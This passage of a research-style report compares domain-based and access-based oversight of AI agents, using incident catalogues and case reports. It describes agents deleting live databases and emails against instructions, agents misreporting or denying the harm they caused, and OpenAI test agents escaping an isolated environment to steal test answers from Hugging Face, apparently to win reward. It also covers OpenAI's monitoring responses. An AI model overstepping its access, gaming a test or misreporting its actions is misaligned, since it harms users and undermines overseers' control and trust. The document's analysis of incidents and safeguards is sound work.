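AIAAIC records an incident's sector, as do some of the labels used with the AI Incident Database. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes an automated tool that labels each incident by harm, type of risk, cause and severity, but not by access. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and scores how far each agent overstepped its task and how much it hid. Most of the cases come from tests by METR or reports by AI companies.

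The closest thing to an access record is agentrisk (2026), a small online list that names the tools involved in its 18 incidents, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. But its categories, like "Financial" and "Security", describe types of problems rather than the fields where the agents were used. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* started with 7,246 raw cases and used an AI model to help find those where agents damaged companies' systems without an attacker. It ended with 188 cases in production environments. Cyera, which sells data-security products, was looking for damage through access, so its count can't show how common other harms are.

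| Catalogue | Incidents | Field of use | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 | Not a core field | A field exists, but is unknown throughout |
| ROGUE-AI | 199 | Type of product only | Only through the label for the cause |
| AIAAIC | 2,249 | Yes | No dedicated field |
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 | In some sets of labels | No dedicated field |
| METR's list | 44 | Not scored | Not scored |
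| agentrisk | 18 | No | Names tools |

Merging two of these catalogues would add the sector to the records, but they still wouldn't show what access the agents had. Someone would have to get that information from the companies involved.

### What an incident report should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed many of the missing entries a year before the Registry appeared. Each report would include the exact model and system version and the non-sensitive parts of the activity log. It would also list, for every tool, the actions the tool allows, the information or services it can access, and whether it requires a key, login or payment details.

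Developers and deployers would keep more detailed records for investigators, including the full log, every tool call the agent attempted, the tool's responses, and the state of the tool before, during and after the incident. They would also record how the agent got access, for instance through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it created. Investigators could then tell whether a coding agent that wiped a database used a key its user had deliberately given it or one it found in a forgotten file.

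Ezell and colleagues' lists don't cover everything a comparison would need. Wang, Zhu and colleagues add the agent's autonomy level, the number of actions since a person last gave input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who suffered the harm. A report would also need the field of use. With invented details, two reports might look like this:

| Entry | Coding agent | CV-ranking agent |
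| --- | --- | --- |
| Field of use | Software | Hiring |
| Access | Could delete live data, using a key found in an old file | Could read applications |
| Last human input | 40 actions earlier | Recruiter chose from the list |
| Checkpoint | None before deletion | Recruiter's review |
| Harm | Customers lost a week of orders | Qualified applicants lost interviews |
| Could anyone undo it? | Partly, from a backup | The list, but not the lost jobs |

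The agent's own account can't replace these records. In ROGUE-AI's replays, one model's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Missing details also make incidents hard to reproduce. Eleven replays caused no harm until they included a product detail that the original report had left out, such as whether the program displayed images in the agent's replies.

Companies have reasons not to share this information. Logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, and a detailed account of a failure may be useful to someone suing the company. Legal duties to report could help. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But customers would have to supply part of the record, such as which accounts they had connected.

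*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists other choices that would affect the data, including who must report, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and whether harm must have occurred. If near misses counted, investigators could learn from cases where a backup or an alert employee prevented harm. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

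How long companies keep their logs could introduce a new bias into these catalogues. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers arrange for no storage at all. Thirty days is usually long enough to investigate a deleted database, but an unfair ranking might take years to discover, and by then the logs would be gone.

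## Case reports of agents that caused damage through their access

Incident catalogues rarely record what access an agent had, but the people who ran the agent sometimes do. A founder whose database was deleted, for example, will often explain which password the agent used and where it came from. Readers can then judge whether the agent's field of use or its permissions would have indicated the risk beforehand in that case. Almost all the cases here became known because an agent misused its access, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is compared with harm from bad advice.

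### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code for people who may not be programmers. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it by returning the database to an earlier version.

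The agent could do this because it worked directly on the database that the live app used. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use, and a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change code. With separate databases, the agent could have wiped only a test copy, even if it ignored every instruction.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a site that teaches data engineering, gave an agent similar power in February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Grigorev used Claude Code to move a second website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written plan. Claude advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

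Terraform keeps a file that lists what it has built. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and started to build them again. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old file across for comparison. The agent put the old file into use and ran the command that deletes everything on the list, which now included the real course platform. Grigorev saw the agent announce the command but let it run because it seemed like a sensible way to remove the duplicates.

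The command deleted the database, the network around it and the automatic backups. Students had submitted two and a half years of homework and projects through the platform, and the loss would have been permanent for the older courses. Around midnight Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and AWS staff found a backup that didn't appear in his console. They used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion.

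Terraform normally shows what it is about to delete and waits for a person to type "yes", but according to Grigorev's timeline, this command ran with automatic approval. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands personally, and the agent can't execute commands or write files. Grigorev also added backups that Terraform doesn't control, a nightly test that restores one of them, and deletion protection on the database. As Grigorev points out, anyone with the right access can still switch that protection off from the command line. It would stop an accidental deletion, but an agent might treat it as an obstacle and switch it off.

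The third deletion had more serious effects on outsiders. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

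To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

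Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that PocketOS has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. A catalogue that relied on Crane's post alone would record three months of bookings as permanently lost. The lasting harm was smaller, though the rental firms still had a chaotic weekend because of an agent they had never chosen to use.

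Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane writes that customers couldn't restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Apart from a separate system for third-party apps, the tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, not in which actions they allow. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, it would have needed a token for the live environment, and that token would presumably also have allowed deleting the live data.

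Railway responded by making volume deletions by programs reversible. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to cancel, but programs' deletions took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a product update from 1 May, extends the 48 hours to programs. An agent with a stray token can still order a deletion, but the owner now has two days to notice and cancel it. This also protects customers who don't know what their old tokens can do.

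All three owners got their data back, but none could have counted on it. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, Grigorev's recovery depended on a backup that customers couldn't see, and Crane still had no definite answer after more than a day. Someone rating these deletions beforehand would have had good reason to call at least the last two irreversible.

### Instructions that didn't hold

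Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards and may have just produced a plausible explanation. The rule itself is more informative, because PocketOS had told the agent not to take such actions, as Lemkin had, and neither instruction prevented a deletion. Crane concludes that the limits must be built into the tokens and the software that carries out the deletion.

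An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an assistant to a personal inbox. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. Yue asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval before acting, but it deleted more than 200 emails without approval. According to Yue's posts on X, messages sent from a phone didn't stop it, so Yue had to run to the computer.

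The same routine had worked well for Yue on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation, and Yue thinks the instruction to wait was lost at that point. If so, a better-worded instruction might have been lost too. An ask rule like the ones in Claude Code would have stayed in force, because it isn't part of the conversation. Yue could also have let the assistant label emails but not delete them, which was enough for the task.

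### A deletion that no agent made

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, and found that it was caused by human error and that no AI was involved. TV4's programme director also blamed a failed backup. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported that a production company, Mastiff, let an AI agent into its server and that the agent deleted the series. That report was easy to believe because it closely resembled the database cases. The raw footage survived, so editors are cutting the series again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

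The first version of the story spread widely. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation in its opening summary, but the body still states as fact that an agent deleted the season. It also mentions an earlier case, apparently PocketOS, in which an agent supposedly wiped out a company by deleting the code the company ran on. The PocketOS agent actually deleted a database, which Railway recovered.

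From the outside, a deletion by an agent looks the same as one by a tired editor. A log of which account ran the command would usually show which of them did it, provided that the agent has its own account. A working backup would have saved the series in either case, and using an account that can't delete finished episodes limits the damage either could do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

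OpenAI (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could find and exploit security flaws. Both models had been adjusted to refuse fewer requests and ran in an environment without direct internet access. The agents left that environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and took them from its production database. As far as OpenAI could tell, they were only trying to get a good score.

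*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's August technical report on the intrusion. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. In OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud. Some of that happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

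Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and told the police. OpenAI deactivated the research model, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, agreed to assess how the models had behaved. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

On paper, these agents had less access to the outside world than a shop's refund agent, which can email customers. An assessor who read a list of their permissions would have concluded that they ran in a closed environment with no route to anyone else's servers.

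OpenAI had better information than that list, however. In May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In its report, OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, because some models had earned rewards after getting around missing or broken tools.

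Domain-based law would have been little help. Testing a model's hacking skills isn't one of the uses listed in the EU AI Act, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. AI companies' own domain categories, such as cybersecurity, did identify these models as worth watching, which is why OpenAI was testing them. But OpenAI had turned some safeguards off for the test, so the models ran with fewer restrictions than they would have for a paying customer.

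Hugging Face, the victim, then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

### Two pauses in training

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it blocked its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools on its research computers, then restored these abilities one project at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

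The attack was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The company had also concluded that another model, Astra, posed a Critical cybersecurity risk under its framework. It is hard to say whether this finding about capability or the incident involving access mattered more.

Many of the new measures concern access. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and reduced programs' permanent privileges. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who saw the alert on 27 June would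 have needed a good reason to let the test continue. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

The measures didn't work completely. On 20 September, an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access sent queries to a public chatbot during an information-search test. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first such incident that OpenAI had disclosed since tightening its controls in August. When the company published the case on 25 September, it again paused the training of its most advanced models. It said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

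On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer, agents searching US government websites had gone beyond what anyone had asked of them. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two incidents. In one, agents found developer keys at the Department of Education that they could use to access government data, although they gathered only public information. In the other, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

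Neither agency found any damage. The commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. These cases would add little to a count of realised harm. Some of OpenAI's other incidents did hurt people. Kahn reports that agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

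The markets regulator's case is also a mild example of permissions that are riskier together. An agent that can both read web pages and post online can publish things its operator never meant to make public. The page in this case was already public, but an agent with the same permissions might publish material from a private one.

### Tests with an open connection

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's model was the only hack reported by mid-August in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

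In Meta's case, an independent testing company had set up its systems wrongly, which let the model reach the internet and hack a third party, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. A model with internet access and a hacking task is dangerous even if it isn't unusually capable. Someone could have found the problem by checking the connection before the test, just as someone at PocketOS could have found the token.

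### How each approach would have scored the cases

The table uses the EU's high-risk test as its example of domain-based classification. Declared permissions are those the operator had knowingly granted. In each column, "yes" means the approach would have called for close oversight before the incident.

| Case | Domain | Declared permissions | Effective access | Control that would plausibly have prevented the loss |
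| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | No | Yes: it could change live data | Yes | Separate test and live databases |
| DataTalks.Club | No: moving a website isn't grading students | Yes: it could delete cloud systems | Yes | A person running every deletion command |
| PocketOS | No | Weakly: it could run commands, but for work on a test copy | Yes: the token covered the whole account | A token unable to delete live data, or a delay before deletion |
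| OpenClaw inbox | Probably not | Yes: it could delete email | Yes | An approval step enforced by software |
| Anthropic's and Meta's tests | No | Yes if the operator meant to allow internet access, otherwise no | Yes | Checking the connection and restricting it to approved targets |
| Hugging Face | No | No: the environment was closed | Yes, once staff saw agents reach the internet in May | Stopping the test at the first warnings |
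| US government sites | No | Weakly: it was a search task | Yes: the agents could use keys they found and post online | Blocking unapproved keys and posts |
| Public chatbot, 20 September | No | No: the agent wasn't allowed online | Yes | Closing the network gap |
| Swedish television series | No agent involved | No agent involved | No agent involved | A working backup |

No case has a clear "yes" in the domain column. This is weaker evidence against the EU's approach than it seems, because nobody in these cases was refused a job or a loan. PocketOS is the hardest case for a defender of the Act's list to explain, since much of the disruption fell on people at rental counters.

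Declared permissions were a good guide to risk in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and OpenClaw inbox cases. In each, the owner had knowingly let an agent delete important data, and an outsider could have spotted the danger in a minute. But this assessment benefits from hindsight. A rule that flagged every agent able to run commands or delete files would cover a large share of coding agents, most of which will never wipe a database. That would be acceptable if the flag led to a light safeguard, such as a separate test database or a two-day delay before deletion, but much harder to justify if every flagged agent needed a licence or a full-time supervisor.

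A rule based on declared permissions would probably have given PocketOS lighter oversight for working on a test copy, as a cautious company should. That would have been a mistake, because the danger came from an old token in a forgotten file. A search of the computer for stored credentials might have found the token before the agent did, but someone would also have had to check what the token could do, and Crane says Railway gave no warning about that.

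A search like that wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where agents left a test environment the company believed was highly isolated. With a model this capable, the operator learns part of its effective access by watching what it does. Oversight based on effective access would therefore need to tighten as soon as an agent reached anything outside its list, even if it did no damage. OpenAI had evidence of such access in May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

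## Serious harm from systems that could only advise or score

A system's access explains how PocketOS lost its database, but it explains much less about some of the worst harm computer systems have done to the public. In several well-documented cases, the faulty system only produced a number or a score, and officials acted on it. Lawsuits allege similar harm from hiring software and chatbots. These cases are the best evidence for sorting systems by field of use, though some are much better established than others.

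### An average treated as a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a financial regulator, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

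Suppose a student claims a benefit for six months while earning nothing, then works for six months at A$2,000 a fortnight. Their A$26,000 in earnings averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The student truthfully reported no income in the first half, but the calculation makes it look as if they hid A$13,000. An expert who studied the method for the official inquiry explains in The Conversation that it assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people with irregular hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

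The calculation couldn't take money from anyone, but the government sent people debt notices based on it, and debt collectors contacted some of them. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business gives higher figures, A$1.73 billion and more than 400,000 people, because it also counts unlawful debts that nobody had paid. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020.

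A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Prime Minister Albanese, quotes the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Their testimony can't establish how far a notice contributed to a death, but the findings about the debts don't depend on it.

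Many people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued even though a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous decisions and several oversight agencies held inquiries. A successful appeal could fix one person's debt while the government kept using the same method for everyone else.

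Robodebt is strong evidence that a calculation can do grave harm in welfare, but weaker evidence that listing welfare as a domain for special oversight would have prevented it. Welfare already had its own laws, a tribunal and watchdogs, and the Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

### A risk score and an accusation of fraud

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used an algorithm to estimate the risk of fraud, and DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the authorities treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The harm came from what officials did to the people they suspected, which included demanding back thousands of euros at a time, rather than from the scores themselves.

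The Dutch House of Representatives investigated in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, found violations of fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned. According to the Associated Press, the inquiry found that even "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that the inquiry held ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself partly responsible, and that accused parents had no real means of defending themselves.

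Some of the consequences were far more serious than financial loss. The Government of the Netherlands' *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (2023) identified 1,819 children of 1,168 affected parents who had been placed in care. It says the scandal may have played a role, and that caution is warranted because some of those placements might have happened anyway.

The number of victims is also less certain than it once seemed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 people who each received €30,000 or more in compensation weren't victims. Compensation payments are therefore a poor measure of how many people the tax authority harmed.

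Politicians and officials chose the harsh policy, so the algorithm alone did not cause the affair. If a high score had led an official to phone the parent and ask for a missing receipt, a false alarm might have taken the family an hour to resolve.

### How an output becomes harm

In both countries an institution treated a doubtful output as a reason to act against someone. The person then had to prove the institution wrong, often with old payslips or receipts. Each institution used the same method on everyone, so it repeated the same mistake. A careless official with a calculator could also make the averaging error, but could not repeat it 400,000 times in a normal career.

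These systems weren't fully autonomous, since people took part throughout. Their involvement didn't help much when their job was to carry out the next step rather than question the previous one. The Agent Incident Registry's 36 records of people acting on an AI system's output suggest that newer systems can do harm in the same way.

### Hiring software on trial

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, concerns software much like the CV-ranking agent. Workday sells systems that employers use to handle job applications. According to Midpage's (2025) summary of the complaint, Derek Mobley and four other people over 40 allege that Workday's AI recommendations led to widespread rejections of older applicants without interviews. Employers choose whether to use the software, and some can switch its AI features on or off.

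The legal theory is disparate impact, meaning a practice hurts one group more than another even if nobody intended it. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other rejected applicants can join. Workday can ask the court to reverse this once more evidence is in.

Workday suggested that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Judge Rita Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to deny those people notice of the case (People of Color in Tech, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin also held that common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantages older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations.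 So, at least at this stage, Workday can't split up the case by pointing out that employers make the final decisions.

The court made several more rulings in 2026:

- In March, Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive.
- In June, the judge let claims under California's employment law proceed. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain, the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from California.
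- The same ruling allowed a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, but threw out a claim of disparate impact by race.
- In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing describes a motion to dismiss as basically a legal "So what?" The judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a claim if everything in their complaint were true, and leaves the question of whether it is true for later.

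### Harm that no single decision shows

The Workday case also shows why discrimination is hard to detect. Suppose a vacancy attracts 20 applicants over 40 and 20 younger ones, all equally qualified. A ranking tool recommends 30% of the younger group and 20% of the older group, so the recruiter sees six younger applicants and four older ones. A gap of two could easily be chance. Over 10,000 such vacancies, the tool recommends 60,000 younger applicants and 40,000 older ones, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain.

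No recruiter would discover this by approving one list at a time. A sandbox or a delay before deletion wouldn't reveal it either, because the agent is doing what its permissions allow and each list is easy to redo. Someone has to decide to compare results by age, collect them from many vacancies, and find out the applicants' ages. Real applicants also differ in experience, so the person comparing them needs to know enough about hiring to judge whether a gap between age groups has a legitimate reason.

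A spending cap can catch a run of small refunds because the system already records the total spent, but a log of tool calls doesn't normally record an applicant's age. Domain-based rules have a clear advantage here, since a hiring law can specify which groups companies must compare and which records they must keep.

### Chatbots and self-harm

In the chatbot lawsuits, the person who reads the output is often the one who acts on it. The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024, alleging that the app caused the death of her 14-year-old son. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen's (2026) summary of the court records, the company's two main defences were that the US Constitution's protection of free speech bars the claims and that the app isn't a "product" under product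 liability law.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Psychiatric Times (2026) overstates the ruling by describing her as rejecting the argument that the output was speech.

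The courts never decided the question because the parties settled. The case ended in October 2026, along with three other families' suits against the company, and the plaintiffs can't file the same claims again. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that month. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions severe revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence of how strong the claims were.

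The litigation against OpenAI is larger and still growing. A California court is coordinating many of the cases. Five of the first eight were wrongful death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December the court was coordinating 33 cases, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

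Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

Moen found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October. Plaintiffs have quoted disturbing messages, but a court would also have to decide whether those messages contributed to the death or injury. So many people use ChatGPT that some of its users would have died by suicide whatever it wrote to them. The lawsuits are therefore much weaker evidence than Robodebt, which a court and a Royal Commission have examined.

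| Case | What the system produced | Who acted on it | What courts or inquiries have found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | An estimate of past income | Officials and debt collectors | The scheme was unlawful |
| Dutch benefits affair | A fraud risk score | Tax officials | The state violated principles of the rule of law |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Rankings and recommendations | Employers, allegedly | Nothing yet on whether the software discriminates |
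| Character.AI suits | Conversation | Users, allegedly | No liability finding; the families settled |
| ChatGPT suits | Conversation and advice | Users, allegedly | No liability finding so far |

The chatbot cases don't clearly favour the EU's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) either, because it doesn't include general conversations with distressed teenagers. People talk to chatbots about whatever is on their minds, so if the allegations are true, a list based on intended purpose could leave out the danger as easily as a list of permissions.

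### Could advice count as a permission?

Someone who wants oversight to follow permissions could reply that giving advice is also an action. Courts have sometimes taken that view of people. In 2017, a US court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide, a case that Psychiatric Times compares with the chatbot suits. On this view, the list of permissions should include "talk to a vulnerable person" and "supply a score for a fraud investigation" as well as "delete files".

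This would fix an obvious weakness. A records summariser would no longer count as powerless just because it can't edit anything, and its operator would have to find out what people do with its summaries. The assessor would also look at the whole process, not just the software. Robodebt's formula could only produce a number, but the scheme that used it could raise a debt against a citizen, and anyone listing the scheme's powers would have put that near the top.

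As a practical limit, Australia could have let its income-averaging formula flag cases for review but required payslips before anyone raised a debt. The government announced a similar limit in November 2019, when it said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

It is hard to decide which advice needs close oversight. The permission "may talk to the public" covers nearly every chatbot, and "may influence a decision" covers nearly all useful software. To narrow these permissions, an assessor has to ask what the advice is about. A plan to cut down gradually over two weeks is harmless for coffee but could kill someone if it is for epilepsy medicine. Similarly, ranking job applicants matters far more than ranking restaurants.

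Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a new lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. The allegation is unproven, but it relies on the rule that only licensed people may practise medicine, which is one of the most familiar forms of domain-based oversight.

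Counting advice as a permission is an improvement, but the list of permissions would then include entries like "recommend doses of medicine" and "rank job applicants", which are effectively domains. An assessor could try to avoid domains by grading how badly an output might affect someone, as Canada's directive does for government decisions. That would work better for unusual cases, such as a homework app that a student starts using for emotional support. But the assessor would still need to know something about medicine or hiring to estimate the harm.

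### What carries over to agents

Much of this evidence comes from systems that weren't agents. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and probably wouldn't count as AI under the EU AI Act, which isn't meant to cover programs that only apply rules written by people. ChatGPT and Character.AI mostly appear in these lawsuits as chatbots, and the Dutch algorithm scored families without choosing any tools. These cases are also famous because they were serious, so they can't show how often a scoring system causes harm.

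People can use an agent's output the same way they use the output of these systems. An employer can rely on a ranking whether it comes from a formula or from an agent that spent an hour looking up each applicant. The agent's longer explanation might even make the ranking more persuasive. The CV-ranking agent is therefore close to the Workday case. The records summariser resembles these systems only broadly, because none of the cases involves a doctor who trusted a wrong summary.

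An agent can also cause harm through both its calculations and its actions. If it calculated a benefit debt, sent the letter and collected the payment, oversight based on permissions would rightly focus on the letter and the payment. But the error might be in the calculation, and an official who approved each payment could approve thousands of wrong ones.

Even the refund agent could do harm that you couldn't predict from its permissions. Suppose it turns down customers who write in broken English more often than others with the same complaint. The retailer's limits apply to refunds the agent tries to make, but it may refuse one without calling the payment tool. The customer gets a polite message, and the log shows no payment for anyone to check.

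## Experiments on incidents and on how agents use privileges

Researchers can study what contributed to an incident by rebuilding it on an isolated computer, changing one detail and running agents through both versions many times. For example, they could remove the stray token from a rebuilt version of the PocketOS incident to estimate whether the company would still have lost its database. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in their ROGUE-AI catalogue this way. Other researchers have offered agents several tools for the same job and recorded how often they chose a more powerful one than they needed.

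### How a replay works

In the replay of the Replit deletion, for example, a user asks an agent to fix a broken search page in a small software project during a code freeze, when nobody may make changes without permission. Programmers normally run a project's tests after a fix. Here the tests use the same database as the live site and begin by rebuilding one of its tables, so an agent that runs them wipes 1,206 live records. The project's notes mention the shared database, so a careful agent can discover the danger before running the tests.

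The matched control has the same request, freeze and tools, but its tests use a temporary database, so running them does no damage. Nothing else differs, so any difference in results too large to be chance must be due to the shared database. After each session, a program inspects the database directly, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

Wang and colleagues measure the effect like this:

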